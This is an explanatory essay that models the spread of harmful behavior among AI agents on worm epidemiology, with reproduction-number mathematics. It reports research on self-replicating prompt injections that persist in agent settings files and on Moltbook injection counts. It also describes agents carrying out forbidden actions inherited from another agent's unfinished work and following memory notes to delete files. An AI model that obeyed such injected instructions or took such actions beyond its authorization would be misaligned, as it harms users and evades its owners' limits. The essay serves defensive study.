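# Computer worm containment techniques as a model for limiting spread among AI agents

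## Computer worms, AI agents and the mathematics of epidemics

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another over a network without a user's help. Since 1988, network engineers have fought worms by slowing their spread, separating parts of the network, isolating infected machines and repairing the flaws that let worms in. AI agents, which are language models that use tools and read and write messages and files, now have a related problem. One agent can pass a harmful instruction, or a harmful piece of half-finished work, to another agent, which adopts it and passes it on. Worm defenses are a natural source of remedies because they have a long record and are based on fairly simple mathematics. But a worm enters a machine through faulty software or a weak password, whereas an agent adopts a behavior because of what a text means, so it is far from obvious which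 defenses would also work for agents.

*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and send a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus is code that adds itself to other programs and stays inactive until its host program runs, usually because someone unwittingly opens a file or starts an application. The name "worm" comes from the "tapeworm" programs in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*. The first real programs called worms, which researchers at Xerox described in 1982, did useful work.

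### Three outbreaks

The Morris worm, written by Robert T. Morris, began to spread on the evening of 2 November 1988. Spafford lists a run on a machine at Cornell University at about 5 p.m., which may have been only a last test, and an infected machine at MIT about an hour later, which may have been the real starting point. The Internet then connected some 60,000 computers, most of them at universities and research centers. By early the next morning the worm was on thousands of them, often in several copies, which used so much computing time that some machines stopped working. According to the US General Accounting Office, GAO (1989), no earlier program of the kind had spread over a network without help from a user or another program. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is uncertain. It reportedly comes from an estimate that a tenth of the computers at MIT were infected, which was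 then applied to the whole Internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly arrived at 1,000 to 3,000. Most sites were clean within two days. Many had disconnected their machines from the network in the meantime, which kept out both the worm and the messages explaining how to remove it.

Code Red was much larger, infecting more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001, with a peak above 2,000 new machines a minute. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) established these figures from traffic records in *Code-Red*, and cite a cost estimate of more than $2.6 billion, later strains included. The worm exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and each infected machine tried Internet addresses at random to find others to infect. A version released six days earlier had barely spread because of a bug that made every copy work through the same list of "random" addresses,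 so new copies mostly tried addresses that older copies had already tried. Once someone corrected the bug, each new copy searched independently and infections grew explosively.

Slammer, also known as Sapphire, appeared on 25 January 2003 and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software that Microsoft had patched the previous summer. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found at least 75,000 infected machines and estimated that the worm reached more than 90 percent of all vulnerable ones within ten minutes. It fit in a single network packet and did not wait for replies, so an infected machine could try addresses as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average. The traffic alone knocked out cash machines and caused flight cancellations. Many sites began to filter it within an hour, which relieved the network but protected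 almost no machines, because the worm had already infected nearly all the vulnerable ones it could reach.

### The epidemic equation

Worms that choose addresses at random spread much like a disease in a population where anyone can meet anyone. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) derived a model of Code Red from this similarity in a few steps.

Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and i the fraction of them that the worm has infected. Let β (beta) be the rate at which one infected machine reaches vulnerable machines. In a short stretch of time dt, the Ni infected machines together reach Ni × β dt vulnerable ones. Some of these already carry the worm, and only the fraction 1 − i is new. The number of new infections, N di, is therefore Niβ(1 − i) dt. Dividing both sides by N and by dt leaves

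di/dt = βi(1 − i)

which has the solution

i(t) = e^(β(t − T)) / (1 + e^(β(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half the vulnerable machines are infected. Plotted against time, this gives a curve in the shape of a stretched S. At first i is tiny, 1 − i is close to 1, and the infected fraction grows exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/β units of time. Growth is steepest at the halfway point. After that the worm wastes more and more of its attempts on machines it already holds, and the curve flattens out toward 100 percent.

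The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, so β was (ln 2)/8.5, or about 0.082 per second. At that rate, an infected machine found a new victim roughly every 12 seconds. (Moore and colleagues give the initial infection rate as 7 per minute, but that is the number of doublings per minute; β is about 4.9 per minute.) Starting from one infected machine out of 75,000, the equation predicts that the worm would infect 90 percent of them in about 165 seconds. The real worm followed the curve early on but took longer overall, because its own traffic had clogged the network after about three minutes.

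That β can be checked independently. For a worm that guesses addresses at random, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) gives β = rN/2³², where r is the number of attempts an infected machine makes per second, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2³² (about 4.3 billion) is the number of possible addresses. With 4,000 attempts a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines, β is 0.07 per second and the doubling time is ten seconds, close to what the monitors recorded.

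Code Red's spread fits the same curve but was slower. Staniford and colleagues fitted it with a β of 1.8 per hour, which implies a doubling time of 23 minutes, while the Slammer analysis puts the doubling time at 37 minutes. By either figure, Slammer spread more than a hundred times faster. The year before Slammer, Staniford and colleagues had warned that a well-designed worm could infect most of its targets in anywhere from a few minutes to an hour, and they called for a computer-security counterpart to the US Centers for Disease Control.

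The equation describes an average worm in a thoroughly mixed population, but outbreaks can depart from both assumptions. *Internet Quarantine* simulated 100 outbreaks of a worm like Code Red. On average, the worm had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines after four hours, but a defender had to allow for 80 percent to cover 95 of the 100 outbreaks. Outbreaks varied this much because a few lucky hits early on greatly affect how fast a worm spreads. Some worms also don't mix evenly. Code Red II, a separate program released two weeks after the July outbreak, mostly tried addresses close to its own, which helped it spread through an organization's internal network once it had got past the outer defenses.

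### The reproduction number and four levers

In the simple equation a machine that catches the worm keeps it forever, so the worm always wins in the end and only the timing varies. Real machines get cleaned, switched off or disconnected. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2003), in *Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis under Dynamic Quarantine Defense*, allow for this with a standard model from epidemiology, the Kermack–McKendrick model, in which infected machines drop out at a steady rate γ (gamma). With s for the fraction of machines still susceptible, it reads

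di/dt = βis − γi

The infection grows when βs/γ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. This ratio is the reproduction number, R, the average number of others that one infected machine infects. It equals βs/γ because an infected machine passes the worm on at the rate βs and stays infectious for 1/γ units of time on average.

An outbreak tends to grow when R is above 1 and die out when R is below 1. With an R of 2, one case leads to two, then four, then eight, and the tenth round alone has over a thousand cases. With an R of 0.8, each round is smaller than the last, and the whole chain averages five cases, including the first. In *Connecting the DOTS*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski gives the example of SARS. Researchers estimated its R at around 0.8 in the months before its major outbreaks, when it appeared in southern China in seven clusters of one to nine people. Even when R is above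 1, a single case may well die out by chance before it spreads.

R measures how many infections each infected machine causes but not how quickly, and with worms, speed is often the harder problem. To bring Slammer's R below 1 by isolation alone, defenders would have had to isolate each infected machine within about 12 seconds on average. For Code Red, the limit was about 33 minutes. *Internet Quarantine* concludes that older results about keeping viruses below the epidemic threshold mostly fail for worms, because worms spread many orders of magnitude faster than viruses while people clean up machines about as fast as before.

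What can a defender change? In an interview, Science News' *All kinds of outbreaks, from COVID-19 to violence, share the same principles*, Kucharski names four factors behind any contagion: how long a case stays infectious, how many opportunities it has to infect others in that time, the chance that an opportunity leads to transmission, and how susceptible the others are. For machines or agents these become

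R = c × p × D × s

where c is the number of contacts per unit of time, p the chance that a contact infects a susceptible recipient, D the length of the infectious period and s the susceptible share of the population. (The earlier β is c times p.) Each factor is a lever, and the familiar worm defenses sort themselves by the lever they pull.

| Defense | What it does | Lever |
|---|---|---|
| Throttling | Limits how fast a machine or agent may reach new recipients | Contact rate |
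| Segmentation | Divides the network or population into parts between which little or nothing can pass | Contact rate, and the number of susceptible members within reach |
| Quarantine | Cuts off a machine, agent or document under suspicion | Infectious period |
| Immunization | Makes infection impossible or unlikely, by a patch, training or a warning | Susceptible population if protection is complete, chance per contact if partial |
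| Diversity | Mixes different software or models, so that members do not all share one weakness | Susceptible population |

Diversity is the opposite of a monoculture, a population in which most members run the same software or the same model.

Because the factors multiply, no single defense has to bring R below 1 on its own. If R is 4, cutting each of the four factors by 30 percent lowers it to 0.96, while cutting only one lowers it to 2.8. Code Red showed the effect of reducing one factor, the number of vulnerable machines. When the worm became active again on 1 August 2001 with its code unchanged, it still spread, but Staniford and colleagues measured a β of only 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8. Owners had been repairing their machines, and a little under 40 percent as many vulnerable ones were left.

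Slowing a worm also has a limited effect on its own, because it only delays the outbreak. A tenfold cut in Slammer's contact rate would have stretched those 165 seconds to about 27 minutes, but the infection would have followed the same S-shaped curve to the same end point. The delay helps only if people or automatic systems use it to find and isolate infected machines.

### Agents and the channels between them

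A language model is a program that takes in text and generates text that continues it. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large set of numbers that are set during training and do not change in ordinary use. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for example by running commands, searching the web, editing files or sending messages. The model receives the result of each action as text and uses it to choose its next step.

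An agent's context is all the text that the model has in front of it when it decides what to do next. It includes the developer's instructions, the user's request, any documents the agent has opened, the results its tools have returned and the record of its earlier steps. The context is normally lost when the session ends, so many agents also keep a memory, which is a set of notes they save and read back into the context of a later session. Agents also produce artifacts, which are lasting objects that one agent writes and another may read. Examples include reports, code files and posts on a message board.

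Instructions and information thus reach the model in the same form. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), prompt injection is possible because applications built on language models cannot reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted outside content. A prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. A self-replicating prompt injection also gets the agent to copy the text into its output, which makes it the closest equivalent to a worm among agents. Forbidden behavior can also spread without an attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe how an agent on a legitimate task finds a forbidden shortcut by itself and other agents then follow its example.

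An infected agent carries the harmful behavior in its context or memory and can pass it on. Infection doesn't change the model's weights, so, as Wu and colleagues point out, the same model can be infected in one session and clean in another running at the same time. In principle, this makes an agent easy to cure by wiping its context, and its memory if the behavior has reached it. But a reset agent is as susceptible as it was before, whereas a repaired computer is protected from the worm that infected it.

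Some channels between agents are there by design, such as messages and delegated tasks in a team. Text also passes through channels that are easy to overlook, including shared files, tool outputs and any online service that agents can write to, even between agents with unrelated tasks. *Share-Borne AI Virus* considers personal assistants that have private memories and cannot contact one another. Alice's assistant reads a report and later drafts a handoff document, which Bob asks his own assistant to read. These two ordinary requests connect the assistants, and because the document lasts, they need not run at the same time.

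Traffic like this looks more like the slow worms that Staniford and colleagues worried about than like Slammer. Those worms spread inside normal communication, so they produce no burst of unusual connections for a monitor to detect.

R can be calculated for AI agents much as it is for worms, except that exposure leads to infection only with some probability. A worm generally infects an unpatched machine it contacts but not a patched one. An agent that has read harmful material may ignore it, refuse it or begin to act on it, and the chance of this last outcome, called adoption, varies with the model and the wording. In the simplest version of the epidemic model that Wu and colleagues propose, R is the number of other agents an infected one hands material to before it recovers or someone isolates it, multiplied by the chance that a recipient adopts the behavior. With five handoffs and a one-in-ten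 chance of adoption, R is 0.5 and the behavior dies out. With a four-in-ten chance, R is 2. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumed five contacts per cycle of activity and projected between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle, depending on the model. The number of handoffs depends on how people have connected the agents, so R for the same model can be below the threshold in one deployment and well above it in another.

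## How behavior passes between agents without a software flaw

A worm like Slammer gets into a computer by making a program do something it wasn't designed to do. Slammer sent Microsoft's database software a message longer than the memory reserved for it. The excess overwrote neighboring memory, and the processor ran it as code. The same message worked on every unpatched copy of the software, and a patch that checked the length of incoming messages fixed the flaw.

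An agent's job is to read text and choose its next step accordingly, so it can pick up harmful behavior from a text without a software malfunction. *AgentWorm* spread between agents without any conventional software exploit, so there was no single faulty line of code to correct. Slammer had to carry its own program for finding and attacking new machines, but a harmful text only has to state an outcome, because the agent can work out the steps itself using the files, accounts and permissions its owner gave it.

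### Three routes, and a stranger one

The simplest route is word-for-word copying. Suppose an assistant summarizes a report containing a line that tells AI readers to repeat that line in whatever they write next. If the assistant complies, its summary carries the line to the next reader. Sometimes the software around the agent does the copying. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mind Viruses* that a shared memory that stores incoming text verbatim can pass on an injected instruction even if no agent is persuaded to repeat it.

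Agents can also adopt another agent's goal and restate it. In one of Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a planted passion for whales wrote to a team of coding agents about whale culture. The coding agents took up the subject in their own words, started a "cetacean acoustic preservation project" and recorded it in their memory files.

An agent may also continue harmful work that another agent began. For example, one agent might look up a customer's refund request, find that company rules forbid the refund, and prepare the payment anyway. A second agent might then take over the case, see that only the last step is left, and send the payment.

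A fourth phenomenon differs from these because no message mentions the trait that spreads. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes this effect, called subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. A "teacher" model with some trait, such as a love of cats, answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers. A second model trained on those answers can acquire the same trait. The effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same model.

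That kind of transmission changes the second model's weights. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect, subliminal prompting, that requires no training. The researchers linked six copies of a small model in a chain and made the first favor a number that the model associates with a certain animal. Each agent then talked to the next. The researchers threw out the few conversations that named the animal and asked every agent for its favorite animal.

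With the number that most increased mentions of lions, the first agent named lions 66 times as often as it did after conversations about random numbers, and the sixth agent still named them six times as often. But lions were one of the stronger cases, and only three of the ten animals still showed a statistically significant effect at the end of the chain. The effect on honesty was much smaller. In a chain of three agents, the choice of number changed scores on a test of common misconceptions by less than two percentage points. The associations also differ between models, so this kind of bias would probably fade at the first agent built on a different model.

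### RogueHandoff-20

The most direct evidence on inherited work comes from RogueHandoff-20, a test by Wu and colleagues with 20 scenarios that range from customer refunds and patient records to the shutdown of an AI model. Each scenario gives the agent four tools. Two only look up information, and their results include the fact that rules out a certain action. The third carries out that forbidden action, and the fourth resolves the case properly.

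The researchers tested each model in every scenario under three conditions. In the normal condition, the agent gets a legitimate task. In the direct condition, a user asks for the forbidden action. In the handoff condition, the agent receives the record of an earlier session in which another agent got the same harmful request, did both lookups and issued the forbidden command. The record stops before the command takes effect, and the only new message is "Continue". The researchers count the agent as causing harm only if a log it cannot alter shows that it carried out the action itself.

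A version of Qwen-27B with weakened refusals produced all 20 histories, because waiting for agents to misbehave naturally would have taken too long. The main results cover four "routes", each a model served by a particular provider. Each figure is the share of scenarios in which the agent carried out the forbidden action.

| Model route | Normal task | Direct request | Unsafe history | Increase over direct request |
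|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% | 45 points |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% | 35 points |

GLM-5.3 carried out a fifth of the harmful requests when a user made them directly, and more than half when they arrived as unfinished work. Seven scenarios changed from safe to harmful, and none changed the other way. For DeepSeek, nine became harmful and none became safe. Qwen's five-point increase means very little, because two scenarios got worse, one got better, and the model complied with nearly every direct request. Two other routes, which could take the pending command only as ordinary text, showed the same pattern. One was a third-party service labeled GPT-5.5, where compliance rose from 21 to 53 percent.

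Wu and colleagues also cut the histories to roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of their length. DeepSeek did no harm with any partial history but did harm with 85 percent of the complete ones. With partial histories, it ran out of time in 22 of 60 attempts, left the other 38 unresolved, and never corrected the problem, so its lack of harm was not resistance. GLM-5.3 Flash did harm in six of 60 attempts with partial histories, all among the 22 cases where the cut left a complete tool command at the end. A fully written command seems to influence the next agent more than a long stretch of reasoning that breaks off.

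These numbers have several limits. One modified model wrote every history, and natural failures may look different. Each model was run only once per scenario and condition, so zero harm in 20 normal tasks is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14 percent. The recipient also saw the history as its own earlier work, which may have given it more authority than a real message from another agent would have.

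The experiment's main limitation is that it ended after one handoff, so no agent passed anything to a third and nobody observed an outbreak. If every agent that did harm also handed on the complete history, GLM-5.3 Flash's 40 percent harm rate would give a reproduction number (R) above 1 at three handoffs per agent. But the benchmark did not measure whether agents would hand it on, and Wu and colleagues warn against inferring R from its results.

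A separate experiment used a history from an actual run. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) had agents manage a stock portfolio with orders to maximize profit, while messages in the simulation pressed them to cut emissions instead. The newer models, all from 2025, resisted this pressure for 30 steps. But Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted when they took over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had given in, even though their instructions were still to maximize profit. Only GPT-5.1 consistently kept to its assigned goal across the experiments. The drifted history came from one selected run, and buying greener stocks is not dangerous. Still, RogueHandoff-20 found the same gap between resisting direct pressure and resisting a predecessor's example.

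### Originating a strategy and adopting one

Wu and colleagues explain their results by distinguishing inventing a harmful strategy from adopting one. An agent that almost never invents a forbidden shortcut may still follow one that looks like established work. The four main routes did harm in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and 40 to 95 percent of handoffs, so a good record on normal tasks is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after exposure.

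This distinction matters a great deal in large populations. Let p be the chance that a clean agent originates a harmful strategy at any one decision. If decisions are independent, the chance of at least one such event in M decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^M

If p is one in 100,000, a single agent making 100 decisions has a 0.1 percent chance of going wrong. A population making a million decisions will produce about ten cases on average, and has a more than 99.99 percent chance of producing at least one. Spread from those first cases depends on contacts, adoption and recovery, not on p. Training that lowers p therefore reduces the number of outbreaks that could start, but does not by itself lower R.

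An outbreak can start without an attacker because the first cases can arise on their own. In July 2026, for example, agents in separate OpenAI test runs began leaving one another notes on an improvised message board. Wu and colleagues also confirmed that test runs meant to be separate can share a network.

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of transmission through memory, using 20 scenarios they designed and 11 models. In the first session, an agent had a harmful goal but lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to act on it, though it could write to a memory that a later agent would read. The later agent had ordinary instructions, an unrelated task and the ability the first one lacked. In one scenario, the first agent's goal was to delete a folder of documentation, but it could only read files, so it left a note in memory.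 The second agent, whose user had asked it to record some changes to the code, followed the note and deleted the team's only copy of the documentation.

The second agent acted on the first agent's goal in 58 percent of runs when the first agent's instructions stated the goal outright, and in 18 percent when they described only what the first agent cared about. Goals also passed from weaker models to more capable ones. The researchers had to plant the first agent's misbehavior through its instructions because current models do not generally pursue such goals, so these figures measure transmission, not how often the problem would arise unprompted.

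A milder form of this spread may occur without a planted goal. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) reports that agents with default settings drifted toward antisocial behavior over repeated rounds of three-player games.

### Prompt injections on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site where AI agents post and reply to one another, appeared on 28 January 2026. In Simula's *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026), Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam examined 19,802 posts from its first three days and found prompt injections in 506 of them, or 2.6 percent. A few accounts produced much of the manipulation. Riegler and Gautam traced 60 of the posts to one account, 59 of them duplicates, and found that another account had written 17 of the 28 comments containing ready-made commands for agents to run. Riegler says in Simula's *New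 security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that the most prolific manipulators were acting on instructions.

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026), a larger study, covered 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and classed 18 percent as harmful. Most of these were classed as manipulative rhetoric, the category where human reviewers most often disagreed with the automatic classifier. Openly malicious posts, such as attempts to steal passwords or get agents to install untrusted software, made up 1.5 percent.

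Both studies count posts, not infections. The Simula report calls the manipulation techniques effective, but its counts do not show how many agents obeyed an injected instruction or passed it on. People can also post through agent accounts, and how much of Moltbook's content comes from agents acting by themselves is disputed. The site does show that an agent reading a public forum will fairly often encounter hostile instructions during its ordinary work.

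*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.3 million Moltbook posts and found that agents ignored the site's gentle guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, until it became an explicit step in a checklist for them to execute. This is indirect evidence about which texts agents act on, and it fits the RogueHandoff-20 result that complete commands influence agents more than unfinished reasoning does.

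### Four assumptions behind worm defenses

The main objection to borrowing from worm defense is that many of its techniques assume things that aren't true of agents: that every copy of a worm is the same, that a machine is either vulnerable or not, that spreading causes unusual traffic, and that data is separate from code. Filters, patches and traffic monitors each depend on at least one of these assumptions. A barrier between two groups of agents doesn't need all four, because it stops anything that would have crossed it, regardless of the wording.

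A filter that recognizes a worm by its pattern of bytes needs a fixed payload. Slammer was easy to filter this way because every copy was the same short packet. Among agents, only word-for-word copying is similar, and the 59 duplicate posts on Moltbook would have been easy to block. A restated goal is worded differently each time, and the conversations in Weckbecker and colleagues' experiment contained nothing objectionable for a filter to match. Rewording also hinders the attacker, however. *AgentWorm*'s infections weakened from one agent to the next mainly because models garbled the text as they passed it on.

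From about 1990, some virus writers made programs that encrypted themselves differently in every copy, so defenders could no longer rely on copies looking alike. But those programs still had to behave in a particular way once they ran, and a disguised worm still had to exploit a particular flaw, so defenders could look for the behavior or the exploit instead. When an agent restates a goal in new words, only the meaning stays the same. Recognizing that meaning at scale probably takes another language model, which may also be open to persuasion.

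Patching depends on the assumption that vulnerability is a matter of yes or no. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, tested this by replaying an agent's session up to the moment it read a prompt injection, then letting it continue several times from exactly that point. Let p(s) be the chance that the agent complies from situation s, and ȳ the overall share of runs in which it complies. The researchers calculated

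V = Var[p(s)] / ȳ(1 − ȳ)

V measures how much the situation determines whether an agent complies. It is 1 if each situation always leads to the same outcome, and 0 if the chance of compliance is the same in all of them. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, V was 0.91 when the model acted without writing out its reasoning. Whether it complied was therefore nearly fixed for a given combination of agent, task and text, but not for the agent alone. With reasoning switched on, V fell to 0.62. Across the reasoning agents and task sets tested, two runs of the same task agreed in only 65 to 94 percent of cases. Reasoning made Qwen3 less likely to comply but made two other models more likely to.

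A patched computer can receive Slammer's packet a million times without harm. But if an agent has a one-in-ten chance of adopting a behavior each time it reads about it, and the readings are independent, it has a 65 percent chance of adopting the behavior within ten readings. Repeated exposure can therefore infect an agent that resisted at first. For an agent with V near 1, repeating the same text in the same situation adds little to the risk.

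Older outbreaks also involved some chance. The Morris worm guessed passwords, so its success depended partly on what users had chosen. ILOVEYOU spread in 2000 through an email attachment that people had to open, so it falls outside the strict definition of a worm. Defenders still had to deal with it, and no software patch could keep people from choosing to open the attachment.

The assumption that spread produces abnormal traffic is more clearly wrong. The slow worms that Staniford and colleagues described already spread without it, and harmful behavior can likewise pass between agents in messages and files they would have written anyway. In Das and colleagues' experiments, a single note in memory could be enough to transmit the behavior, and a note could still take effect after 100 sessions of unrelated work. Crude campaigns are still easy to detect. Any monitor of posting rates would notice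 the one that 10a Labs found on Moltbook, which reached about 5,000 posts in a minute.

Worms cross the line between data and code. Slammer, for example, got processors to run incoming data as a program. It relied on a mistake in the software, which programmers could fix, but agents take instructions from text as part of their normal operation. Programmers deliberately leave files in their projects that tell coding agents how to work, and *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that agents follow these instructions more often than not, though they consistently obey some kinds and almost never obey others. An agent that ignored all instructions in files would be safer but much less useful. Word-processor documents with built-in macros, small programs that run when someone opens the file, posed a similar dilemma in the 1990s.

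One response is to train models to rank instructions by source, so that the developer's instructions outweigh anything the agent reads later. Menon and colleagues found that a model's ability to do this was a poor predictor of how well it resisted inherited drift. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at putting the developer's instructions first, yet it drifted when it took over from GPT-4o-mini.

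Inherited work is hard to classify as data or instructions. A record of earlier steps is data because it reports what happened, but it also contains a plan and perhaps a command waiting to be run. Even with a correct label, the next agent would not know whether to continue. Wu and colleagues therefore propose a different check. Before changing anything, the agent that takes over must establish who is authorizing the action now, on what target, and within what limits.

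## How fast harmful behavior spreads among agents

How far harmful behavior spreads from the first agent depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects. Researchers have estimated R for agents in two ways. *AgentWorm* measured how often a single contact succeeds and multiplied that by an assumed number of contacts, estimating two to four new infections per infected agent in every cycle of activity. *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran outbreaks in simulated groups and counted who infected whom, finding one to two new infections over an agent's whole infectious life. Individual exposures succeeded more often in the second study, so the gap comes mainly from how each study defined a contact.

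### A worm that can return after cleaning

AgentWorm, first published as ClawWorm, is an attack that researchers built and tested on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. An infected agent saves the harmful instructions in a settings file that OpenClaw loads at every start, and passes them to agents it meets in shared chats. The researchers ran 2,250 trials in a closed network, with five language models, three delivery routes and three harmful tasks. They counted a trial as a success only if the target saved the instructions, carried them out after a restart and passed them on. Success rates by model ranged from 0.40 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.84 for Minimax-M2.5. In a further 90 trials, the infection survived five restarts every time, and no agent removed it unprompted.

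The researchers then projected these rates onto a population of 40,000 agents, in which a cleaned agent can catch the worm again at once. In each cycle an infected agent contacts c others, each contact succeeds with probability p, and owners clean a share g of the infected agents. While almost everyone is still clean, each case adds cp new ones, so the number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + cp per cycle before cleaning. The model runs in continuous time, so the researchers turned both figures into rates:

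β = ln(1 + cp) and γ = −ln(1 − g)

Because cleaned agents become susceptible again, the susceptible share is always 1 − i, and the epidemic equation becomes

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

A small outbreak grows if β/γ is above 1. It levels off when the infected share reaches 1 − γ/β, because new infections and cleanings then balance.

The researchers assumed that each agent makes five contacts per cycle and that 5 percent of infected agents are cleaned each cycle. For Kimi-K2.5, cp is 2.0, the infection rate β is ln 3, or 1.10, and the recovery rate γ is −ln 0.95, or 0.051. The ratio β/γ is about 21, and the infection settles at 95 percent of the population. For Minimax-M2.5, the ratio is 32 and the infection settles at 97 percent. The most resistant model ends up barely better off than the least resistant one because an infection lasts about 20 cycles, which is long enough for it to spread even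 with a mediocre success rate.

What if owners cleaned more? With half of all infected agents cleaned per cycle, the model still settles at 37 to 58 percent infected, and the researchers conclude that frequent cleaning cannot prevent a large outbreak by itself. Their own formula contradicts this. The outbreak dies out once γ exceeds β, which means

g > cp / (1 + cp)

With Kimi-K2.5, one affected agent becomes three in a cycle, so owners have to clean more than two of every three affected agents for the number to fall. The table shows the results of the formulas for all five models, assuming five contacts per cycle.

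| Model | Success per contact | Infected in the long run, 5% cleaned | Infected in the long run, 50% cleaned | Share to clean per cycle to end the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.40 | 95% | 37% | 67% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 0.56 | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.78 | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.84 | 97% | 58% | 81% |

These targets are demanding, but they fall quickly if agents have fewer contacts. At the average success rate of 0.63, the share of infected agents that must be cleaned per cycle is 76 percent with five contacts per cycle, 56 percent with two and 39 percent with one. This is consistent with the researchers' own curves, in which cleaning half the infected agents per cycle ends the outbreak at one contact but not at two.

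The model does not specify how long a cycle lasts in clock time, so it is unclear whether anyone could clean two thirds of the infected agents in one cycle. In one published exchange, an agent altered its settings file 25 seconds after the harmful message arrived and was recruiting a newcomer within two minutes. Only automatic cleaning could keep up with that pace. If a cycle is closer to a day, people might be able to do the cleaning.

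The success rates may also be too high or too low for estimating spread. Each target faced up to three attempts of up to eight messages. On the first attempt alone, Kimi-K2.5's rate was 0.22 and Minimax-M2.5's was 0.62, which would lower the required cleaning to 52 and 76 percent. But some agents refused to run the harmful task and still passed the worm on. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55 percent of trials, which is a better figure for estimating spread than its 40 percent success rate. The researchers expect slower spread outside the laboratory, where an agent has other messages to attend to and a person may notice a strange request.

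### Counting infections between assistants

*Share-Borne AI Virus* simulated 36 workplaces, households and social groups instead of assuming a contact rate. Each had 3 to 12 people, who asked their own assistants to read, write and edit files. One file carried the attack at the start, and the study ran every setting twice with each of four models.

Assistants that read an infected document adopted the planted goal in 69 percent of cases for the most resistant model and 100 percent for the least resistant. But only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read carried the goal, depending on the model, partly because infected assistants often left it out of their own writing. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced it in 83 to 86 percent of new documents, and the other two models did so about half as often. By the end, a single seed document had infected between 38 percent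 of assistants (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 98 percent (DeepSeek-V4-Pro). The range was 27 to 91 percent for goals that would weaken security, leak data or falsify records.

To estimate R, they built three larger groups of 30 people, planted three infected documents in each and ran every model once per group, for 12 runs in all. They traced each infection to the last infected source the assistant had read, and calculated R separately for early and later infections.

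| Model | Adoption after reading (small groups) | R, infected in steps 0–15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Assistants reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 1.3 | 0.9 | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 90–100% |

R fell below 1 as clean assistants ran out. Until then, the outbreaks grew almost linearly, by about one new assistant every two time steps, which the researchers attributed to how rarely assistants met an infected document. The small population may also explain some of it, because an outbreak that starts with three cases among 30 assistants can only grow tenfold. With an average early R of 1.66 and a typical gap of ten steps between one infection and the next, cases would double roughly every 14 steps. The runs ended after 51 to 55 steps, so there was little room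 for a long exponential phase.

### Superspreaders and long-lived documents

The number of others each assistant infected varied widely around the averages. Of the 318 assistants that became infected in these 12 runs, 53 percent infected no one, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69 percent of all transmissions. Some caught the infection too late to pass it on, but even among those infected by step 30, 43 percent infected no one.

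Epidemiologists call this pattern superspreading and measure it with a dispersion parameter, k. A smaller k means that a smaller share of cases causes most of the transmission. Estimates for SARS and COVID-19 range from about 0.1 to 0.6. In comparison, k was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-5.6 Luna showed no such concentration, and none of its assistants infected more than three others.

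Superspreading matters for defense because it makes outbreaks less likely to take off. If the number of infections per case follows the usual negative binomial distribution, the chance q that the chain from a single case dies out is the smallest solution of

q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k)

The pooled values from the 12 runs (R = 1.66, k = 0.79) give a q, the chance that a single introduction dies out, of about 64 percent. If all cases were equally infectious and only chance affected how many others each one infected, q would be about 33 percent. The calculation is rough because the pooled k includes late infections, but it suggests that most single introductions would die out and a few would spread widely.

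When assistants share files, a document can be the superspreader. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a document written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Including the assistants those 14 went on to infect, the document accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. In another run, one assistant read an infected document and never adopted the goal, but three others read it later. Those three and their successors made up 25 of the 28 infections.

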